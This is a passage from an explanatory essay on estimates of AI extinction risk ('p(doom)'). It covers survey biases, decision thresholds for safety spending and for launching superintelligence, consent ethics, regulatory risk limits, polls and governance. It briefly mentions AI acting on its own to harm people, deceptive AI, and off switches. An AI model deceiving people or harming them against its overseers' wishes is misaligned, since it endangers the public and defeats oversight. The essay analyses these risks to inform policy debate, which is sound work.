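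The people who answer these surveys may also be unrepresentative. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people to its latest survey, and only about one in ten replied. The researchers think the survey probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the journals and conferences it drew on. People who worry about extinction may also be more willing to answer a survey about it. In an extreme case of this self-selection, the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50 percent to a similar question.

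Survey medians also leave out people who think the question has no sensible answer. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at 60 to 80 percent, others thought it was low, and a third group said too little is known to estimate it. A median of those answers would not count the third group.

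Harford suspects that many people who state a p(doom) aren't sincerely trying to predict anything. A forecast can also start a conversation, attract attention or build a reputation. In the early 20th century, Roger Babson became famous for economic forecasts based on ideas from Newton. The forecasts didn't work especially well, but he heavily advertised the ones that succeeded. Harford thinks talk of extinction similarly brings attention to AI companies, while other dangers, such as nuclear war, get less attention.

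If someone has a motive to exaggerate, that is a good reason to discount their estimate, but it doesn't give us a better estimate. Companies also have an interest in calming regulators and customers. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, speaking in a series of interviews with current and former AI researchers, encouraged viewers to be suspicious because the company pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

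### How one estimate rose fivefold

A p(doom) can depend heavily on the method used to produce it. An amateur forecaster who published his on a forum two years running gave probabilities to 11 claims about AI in 2025 and multiplied them to get 37.5 percent. That seemed far too high to him, so he adjusted it down to 3.38 percent because earlier prophecies of doom had failed, superforecasters were less worried, and insiders in companies and government seemed calm.

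A year later his probabilities for the 11 claims came to 42.2 percent, only slightly higher than before. But he had decided that most of his adjustments were mistakes. He kept only the one for superforecasters, whose median was 0.88 percent by 2050, and gave their number a weight of 60 percent and his own 40 percent:

0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 42.22 = 17.42 percent.

With the old adjustments, his estimate would have risen only to about 4 percent, so nearly all the increase came from changing how he combined the numbers. He admits that the weight of 60 percent is largely arbitrary. A weight of 80 percent would have given about 9 percent, and a weight of 40 percent about 26 percent. The superforecasters were also estimating a different event, the deaths of at least 10 percent of humanity.

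He deserves credit for showing how he reached his estimate, since most people who state a p(doom) don't. The two decimal places are meaningless, but readers can see which assumptions matter and try different ones.

### Why an unknown probability isn't a low one

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued on his blog Marginal Revolution that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI, just as nobody at the beginning of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of what was coming. He accepted that extinction is a distant possibility but said the same of every other specific future, and he concluded that people should "take the plunge". He also thought long discussions of the subject make people too pessimistic, because it is easier to explain how everything could be destroyed than how a complicated world could hold together.

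Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, the situation would be extremely uncertain, but nobody would conclude that it was safe.

Cowen might have meant that because things rarely kill all of humanity, we should assume AI won't either. Alexander answers that the risk we estimate this way depends on what we compare AI with. None of about 100 major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But on perhaps a dozen occasions a more intelligent human species has developed from an older one, and he says the older species died out each time, which suggests a risk near 100 percent. Anyone who prefers one comparison has to argue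 for it, which is as hard as arguing about AI directly.

Cowen might also have meant that extinction must be improbable because it is one of many possibilities. But the possibilities needn't be equally likely, and anyone can invent more harmless ones. It is also unreasonable to treat the probability of a danger as zero until somebody proves the danger is real. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence the virus spread between people, although there was also no evidence that it didn't.

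Alexander goes too far when he says that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it 50 percent. This treats "everyone dies" and "not everyone dies" as equally likely just because there are two of them, which is a version of the counting he had rejected. Someone who instead listed extinction, a lesser disaster and a good outcome would give extinction 33 percent by the same method, so ignorance doesn't support any particular number.

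We can see why uncertainty often raises the number people should use. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that the risk is only 0.1 percent, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the worriers are right and it is 20 percent. Their overall probability is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.09 percent.

This is about 20 times as high as the figure they consider most likely. They would have to be almost certain that the worriers are wrong to end up near 0.1 percent. Someone who thinks nobody can predict the future shouldn't be that certain.

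Cowen's point is stronger when applied to r, the share of the risk that a precaution removes. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, the effects of a pause or a new regulator are also hard to foresee, and either might make things worse. Alexander doesn't address this in his reply. He shows that uncertainty is no reason to feel safe, but anyone arguing for a particular precaution still needs evidence that it works.

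### Where each choice flips

A decision requires knowing only which side of a threshold the probability is on. One reader of Hanania's article *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* thinks that a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction call for very similar policies. Whether that is right depends on where a given policy's threshold lies.

Suppose we value a life at $10 million and know only that p, the chance that everyone dies, is between 0.1 and 50 percent. One decision is whether to fund the safety program described earlier, which costs $8,500 per person over ten years and removes a tenth of the risk. Another is whether to launch superintelligence now or never. People can expect to live 40 more years without it and 50 more after a successful launch, while a failed launch kills everyone.

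| Probability of catastrophe | Net value of the program per person | Adopt it? | Average years left after a launch | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −$7,500 | No | 49.95 | Yes |
| 0.5% | −$3,500 | No | 49.75 | Yes |
| 1% | +$1,500 | Yes | 49.5 | Yes |
| 5% | +$41,500 | Yes | 47.5 | Yes |
| 10% | +$91,500 | Yes | 45 | Yes |
| 20% | +$191,500 | Yes | 40 | Break-even |
| 50% | +$491,500 | Yes | 25 | No |

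The program is worthwhile if the risk is at least 0.85 percent, and the launch is worthwhile if the risk is below 20 percent. People whose estimates fall between those thresholds should support both, although in public debate the two usually have support from opposing sides. The program can also change whether the launch is worthwhile. Someone who puts the risk at 22 percent should refuse to launch without the program but could accept a launch with it, because the program would cut the risk by a tenth, to 19.8 percent.

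Rough probabilities are nearly good enough for deciding on the program. The researchers' medians of 5 and 10 percent support it if most of that risk is a risk of death, as the optimists' estimates did. Prakash Narayanan's "maybe 5%" also supports it, but his estimate of zero does not. The decision depends more on the exact estimate if the program works badly. If it removes only a thirtieth of the risk, the probability needed to justify it rises to 2.55 percent, which is above Pope and Belrose's 1 percent and just below Adelstein's 2.6 percent.

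Before the institute's forecasts can be compared with the threshold, they must be converted into each person's chance of dying, because the event they describe would kill more than a tenth of the world's population but perhaps not everyone. If progress is rapid, the median expert's forecast of 10 percent by 2100 gives each person a 1 to 10 percent chance of dying, which is enough to justify the program. If progress is slow, the forecast of 2 percent gives a chance of 0.2 to 2 percent, which could be above or below the threshold. The AI forecasters' figure of under 0.5 percent by 2030 is below the threshold however many people die, but it covers only the first few years. People who disagree about the program may therefore disagree about how fast AI will improve.

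Deciding on cheaper precautions takes an even less precise probability. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI safety only has to lower the risk by one in 65,000 to be worth spending. If it removed a tenth of the risk, it would be justified at any risk above about 0.015 percent, which is well below the bottom of the table. Someone who, like Ibrahim, can say only that the risk is "not zero" might still want to know that it isn't as low as one in a million, but wouldn't need to know much more.

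The launch is different because its threshold is in the middle of the published estimates. The researchers' median of 10 percent supports launching, and their mean of 18.3 percent narrowly does too. According to Hanania, though, a quarter of them put the risk above 25 percent, which is high enough to refuse. Hinton's range ends exactly at the threshold. No available method can reliably distinguish 15 percent from 25 percent, so p(doom) can't settle this choice. A larger gain from launching would make the choice easier, since almost every published estimate is below Bostrom's threshold of 97 percent.

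The case for a short delay can be just as sensitive to the probability. Suppose a successful launch would prevent 62 million deaths a year, and waiting a year would remove a tenth of the risk. The delay would then save more lives than it would lose if the risk is above about 7 percent. The researchers' median estimate was 5 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024, so someone who relied on it would have switched from opposing the delay to supporting it, even though the median could double with few researchers changing their minds. Someone who gave every researcher equal weight should use the mean, which was well above 7 percent in both years but depends heavily on the people who gave very high numbers.

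### What the surveys don't measure

Researchers answering the AI Impacts question estimated the chance of catastrophe from all future AI. Applying these rules to a launch decision requires the risk from launching one system at a particular time, so even an accurate answer to the question wouldn't quite be the right number.

The researchers' answers presumably also allow for some precautions, as Christiano's did. Some forecasters on the institute's panel thought a catastrophe killing 10 percent of humanity was unlikely because smaller disasters would first persuade governments to act. The study of 272 experts is better on this point because the experts estimated the risks both with and without reasonable, cost-effective precautions. With precautions, the number of risks given more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to 5. These estimates are still only opinions, but they do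 address whether precautions work.

A single number also doesn't help anyone choose between precautions. Harford tells of a mainframe computer company that had carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want. Its planners hadn't seriously considered whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles, so even a perfect forecast would have been little use. Similarly, a government that knew p(doom) was exactly 10 percent still wouldn't know whether to spend money on defenses against engineered viruses or on tests for deceptive AI.

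Better estimates are valuable when they could change a decision. Suppose the risk of the launch in the table is equally likely to be 5 or 45 percent. The average is 25 percent, so people who can't find out more should refuse and keep their 40 years. If a test could reveal the true figure, they would launch at 5 percent and get 47.5 years on average, and refuse at 45 percent and keep 40. Before taking the test, they could therefore expect an average of 43.75 years each, 3.75 more than without it. The test wouldn't change the decision about the safety program, which is worth adopting at either probability.

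## Who may accept the risk for everyone else

Suppose a man takes $100,000 of his neighbor's savings without asking and puts it into a venture that has an 80 percent chance of paying her $1 million. The expected payout is $800,000, and she might have agreed to the bet. But it was her money, so she can reasonably object even if the venture succeeds. Some critics of AI companies make the same objection to building superintelligence. They think a few companies or governments have no right to stake everyone's lives on it, even if the gamble is a good one.

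Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a drawbridge as it starts to open. The driver asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. They would obviously refuse. Häggström points out that the driver at least asks, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked almost none of the eight billion people his products might endanger.

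Refusing is easy here partly because five minutes is worth so little. If one passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital was across the bridge, that passenger might want to jump, but the driver would still need to ask the others.

### Russian roulette and the unsafe plane

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote one of the standard textbooks on AI, compares the AI race to Russian roulette. He thinks governments that let private companies play it "with every human being on earth" are failing in their duty (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). A revolver with one bullet in six chambers kills 17 percent of the time, which is within Musk's range of 10 to 20 percent. But Russell's complaint doesn't depend on the odds, because nobody may fire a revolver at a stranger even if only one of its 100 chambers is loaded.

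*Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), by the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, uses the comparison differently. They believe a superintelligence is impossible to control, so they put a live round "in almost every chamber". Someone with a p(doom) of 10 percent will reject that forecast. Hunt and Yampolskiy also argue that companies should have to prove their products safe before release, which a person with a much lower p(doom) than theirs could accept.

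Roulette also shows how repeated risks add up. Häggström warns that if a 2 percent risk is acceptable for one new model, it is presumably acceptable for the next one and for every competitor's. After 35 releases at 2 percent each, humanity's chance of survival is 0.98³⁵, or about 49 percent. This assumes that the risks are independent, though in practice a safe release may provide some evidence about the next one.

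The comparison to Russian roulette leaves out the potential benefits of AI, which is why Bostrom prefers a comparison to surgery. It also leaves out safety research, which may lower the risk.

Another common comparison is with a plane that has a 10 to 20 percent chance of crashing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that almost nobody would tolerate a 10 percent risk from a plane or a drug, while inside an AI company the same number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. But most passengers would still refuse to board if an engineer said "10 percent" because she had no idea whether the plane would fly. When Russell asked an audience in 2023 about boarding a plane, he described one that nobody had tested and gave no chance of a crash (Fortune, 2023).

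The plane comparison shows how high these probabilities are by everyday standards. But a passenger can stay at home, whereas nobody can opt out of a failed launch of superintelligence. The comparison also implies that staying at home is safe. The drug comparison is more accurate in that respect, because people with a fatal illness do accept treatments that have a 10 percent chance of killing them, though each patient decides only for themselves.

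### Whether everyone has to agree

A doctor needs a patient's informed consent before treating them. Applying this rule to superintelligence would give every person on Earth a veto, and at least one of eight billion people would certainly use it. The same rule would have stopped railways and power stations. Häggström therefore accepts that individual consent is too much to ask. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom he cites, thinks anything less shouldn't be called informed consent, because it leaves people unable to opt out.

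Häggström asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his later essay on Bostrom's paper, he specifies that the consent should come from a solid majority of the world's population, and he complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

No institution could hold such a vote, and many governments don't hold fair elections at all. A majority vote also wouldn't mean that the minority had consented. Someone who voted against the launch and died as a result would still have been killed by a decision other people made. Young children, who have the most years to lose, couldn't vote. Still, losing a vote is very different from never having one. Democracies impose smaller risks on minorities all the time, usually under rules that those minorities can challenge and help to change.

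Hansson has suggested a different test, by which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, people put up with danger from other people's cars because they can drive too. Superintelligence might pass this test if everyone shared in the longer lives and the wealth, but no company has made a binding promise that they would.

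### The deaths that a ban would cause

Supporters of a fast launch reply that a ban also causes deaths, and that the people who die waiting for cures didn't agree to the ban either.

This reply shows that doing nothing isn't neutral, but not that the two kinds of death are morally alike. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined rescuers who are driving to save five people when they find someone trapped on the road ahead. She thought they must not run over the trapped person, even though the five will die if they stop. Police who blocked the road would prevent a rescue, but most people wouldn't accuse them of killing the five, because the rescuers had no right to take that route.

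Launching superintelligence differs from Foot's example in two ways. It would put people at risk of death instead of certainly killing them, and most of those people also need the rescue, since they will eventually become ill or old. Someone who stands to gain from the rescue has less reason to complain about the risk than a bystander who gets nothing. The distinction between causing a death and failing to prevent one therefore still matters, but less than it does in Foot's example.

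Giving extra weight to deaths that a launch causes makes delay easier to justify. Suppose a launch has an 80 percent chance of success, and a death it causes is twice as bad as one it would have prevented. The reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay then falls from about 0.6 percentage points to 0.3.

Weighting losses more heavily than gains has less effect on the choice between launching now and never when the gain is very large. In Bostrom's simplest model, counting a year of life lost in a failed launch ten times as much as a year gained lowers the break-even risk only from 97 to 77 percent. If success brings just 20 extra years, even double weight lowers it from 33 to 20 percent. So someone who opposes a launch that would bring 1,400-year lives at a 20 percent risk can't rely on this weighting alone. They have to hold that people have a right not to be put in such danger without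 some say in it, however good the average result.

### How the old and the young differ

The people who would gain from an early launch aren't quite the same people who would bear most of the loss. Suppose a launch today has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and ten years of work would halve that. The following table uses round survival figures close to those in rich countries:

| Age now | Chance of surviving ten years without a launch | Chance of surviving a launch today | Chance of living to and surviving a launch in ten years |
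|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 80% | 89% |
| 50 | 95% | 80% | 86% |
| 80 | 40% | 80% | 36% |

An 80-year-old who cares only about reaching the cures should want to launch now, while the other two should wait. Younger people also have more years of ordinary life to lose. If a successful launch adds 20 years of life, launching now rather than never breaks even at a risk of about 71 percent for someone with eight years left (20/28) and 25 percent for someone with 60 years left (20/80).

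Bostrom adds that people who are sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable, because they have less to lose and more to gain. Many ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that anyone who accepts such a theory should favor an earlier launch than his main models recommend.

In a group of nine 20-year-olds and one 80-year-old, waiting to launch raises each young person's chance by about 9 percentage points and lowers the old person's by 44. The young people's total gain of 82 points outweighs the loss, so the group should wait. If the old person's interests count double, the loss becomes 88 points and the group should launch immediately.

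Bostrom argues that the poor are not an exception, even though poor countries have younger populations and the young have more time to wait. He says people in rich countries live so much longer that they still have more years left on average.

Bostrom's conclusion also depends on who counts as worse off. An old person has fewer years left but has already lived more. Bostrom considers a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless one of them gets the only dose of a treatment. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just for having lived less, so he rejects counting only the years already lived. He prefers to count the total length of each life, which in rich countries still favors many older people, because the young can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress.

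Bostrom describes a "full cup" view, in which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. This view would make the best date to launch superintelligence significantly later, since the old have little left to gain and the young could lose the decades that matter most. Bostrom rejects it because he thinks extra years seem unappealing mainly when they come with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

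He identifies the worse off by how long they would live without superintelligence. This is a weakness, because small children would have the shortest lives after a failed launch, and someone who gives priority to the worst-off should care about them too. That is a reason to wait, and it could cancel some or all of the effect he describes.

### What safety regulators allow

Governments already decide how much danger companies may impose on the public. Russell told NDTV that governments should do the same for AI by setting an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. Existing standards measure risk in different units.

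The US Federal Aviation Administration sets its target for each kind of failure that could destroy a large airliner. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has targets for damage to a reactor's core and for deaths among people living nearby. Britain's Health and Safety Executive explained its limits for industry in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

| Regulator | Event | Limit or target |
|---|---|---|
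| Federal Aviation Administration | A given failure destroys an airliner | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | An accident damages a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | An accident promptly kills a given nearby resident | About 1 in 2 million per year |
| Health and Safety Executive | Work kills a given worker | 1 in 1,000 per year |
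| Health and Safety Executive | An industrial risk kills a given member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Health and Safety Executive | One accident kills at least 50 people | 1 in 5,000 per year |

Russell has proposed stricter limits. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025) reports that he uses one in ten million a year for a nuclear meltdown and suggests between one in 100 million and one in a billion for human extinction. The meltdown figure is 1,000 times as strict as the American target for core damage, so it isn't a good guide to what regulators require.

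Even the official limits are far below most people's p(doom). A 10 percent risk spread over ten years is about 1 percent a year, or 100 times the British limit for the public. Pope and Belrose's estimate of 1 percent, spread over the same decade, would be about equal to the annual risk of the most dangerous job that the British regulator tolerates.

But a launch might happen only once, and the result depends heavily on how we convert an annual limit:

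| How to apply the British limits | Highest allowed risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| Count the whole risk in the year of the launch | 0.01% |
| Spread it over ten years | 0.1% |
| Spread it over an 80-year life | 0.8% |
| Extend the limit for accidents that kill 50 people | 1 in 800 billion per year |

The last row assumes that an accident that kills twice as many people is acceptable only if it is half as likely. Safety engineers often use this rule, but nobody designed it for eight billion deaths. The first three rows count only each person's own chance of dying, so they treat the death of everyone at once as no worse than the same number of separate deaths.

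Regulators can also check their numbers in ways that wouldn't work for superintelligence. Engineers test aircraft parts until they break, and investigators study every crash to make the next plane safer, but nobody would be left to investigate an extinction. Airliners aren't meant to cure disease, so aviation standards make no allowance for a technology that could also prevent millions of deaths. Medicine regulators do make such an allowance, but for patients who have agreed to the treatment.

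One British rule would apply fairly well to AI. It requires a company that stays within the risk limit to reduce the risk further, unless the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Under such a rule, an AI company couldn't skip a cheap precaution just because its own estimate of the danger was low.

### What the public wants

Recent polls show that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, though the size of the majority depends on the question. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the speed was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

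Other pollsters got larger majorities by giving people two options. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that eight in ten of 1,001 registered voters preferred a careful approach that manages the risks, while two in ten wanted to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. An Axios Harris poll earlier that year asked whether companies should get AI right even if progress is slower, or move fast and risk mistakes, and 77 percent chose the slower option, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). Few people would favor mistakes, so the more neutral AP-NORC question is probably a better measure.

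People can want AI slowed without wanting it banned. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults, conducted with YouGov. Most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and many hoped AI would lead to medical discoveries.

The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found the same preference when it asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 to choose between mandatory safety standards and various alternatives. Voters preferred standards to no regulation by 78 to 8 percent and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21 percent (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). In the same survey, 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

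Older people don't seem to want the haste that Bostrom's argument recommends to them. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 70 percent of people under 30 and 60 percent of people aged 60 and over said this in the AP-NORC poll. That age gap fits his argument, as does the Fox poll, but most older people still want AI to slow down. The Axios Harris poll found the opposite pattern, with 91 percent of baby boomers and 74 percent of Generation Z preferring the slower option. Bostrom accepts that people's stated preferences may not match their interests, since they may care about their grandchildren or expect less from AI than he does.

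None of these questions asked people what chance of extinction they would accept in exchange for a longer life. Many respondents may not have been thinking about extinction. One truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press was mainly worried about self-driving trucks. When the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* asked 300 people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, only 24 percent mentioned AI. So the polls are good evidence that the public wants rules, but they can't count as informed consent to a particular risk or informed refusal of it.

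Americans also make up only about 4 percent of the world's population. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that majorities in most of the countries surveyed think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and that people in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic. A worldwide vote of the kind Häggström wants might therefore be more favorable than an American one, although the surveys were about AI in general, not superintelligence.

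### Who decides now

For now, AI developers mostly decide how much risk to accept for everyone else. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty.

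An outside auditor could still help by telling a board something its staff had missed. But the accord gives the public and other countries no part in the decision to launch, and a company's board has a duty to its shareholders, who would receive much of the gain.

The companies aren't entirely free either. Russell believes that the head of every leading AI company would like to stop racing, but that investors would replace any of them who stopped alone. One of these executives told him privately that the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because it would finally make governments regulate. If Russell is right, competition keeps the companies in a race that none of their heads would choose, which is a strong reason for governments to decide whether it continues.

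Current and upcoming laws mostly require companies to explain what they are doing. California already makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar requirements. The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, but it has postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027 or later. Congress had passed no comparable national law by early December 2026.

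None of these laws sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. If a company concluded that its next system had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, it might have to publish a plan for managing the danger, but launching the system wouldn't exceed any numerical limit.
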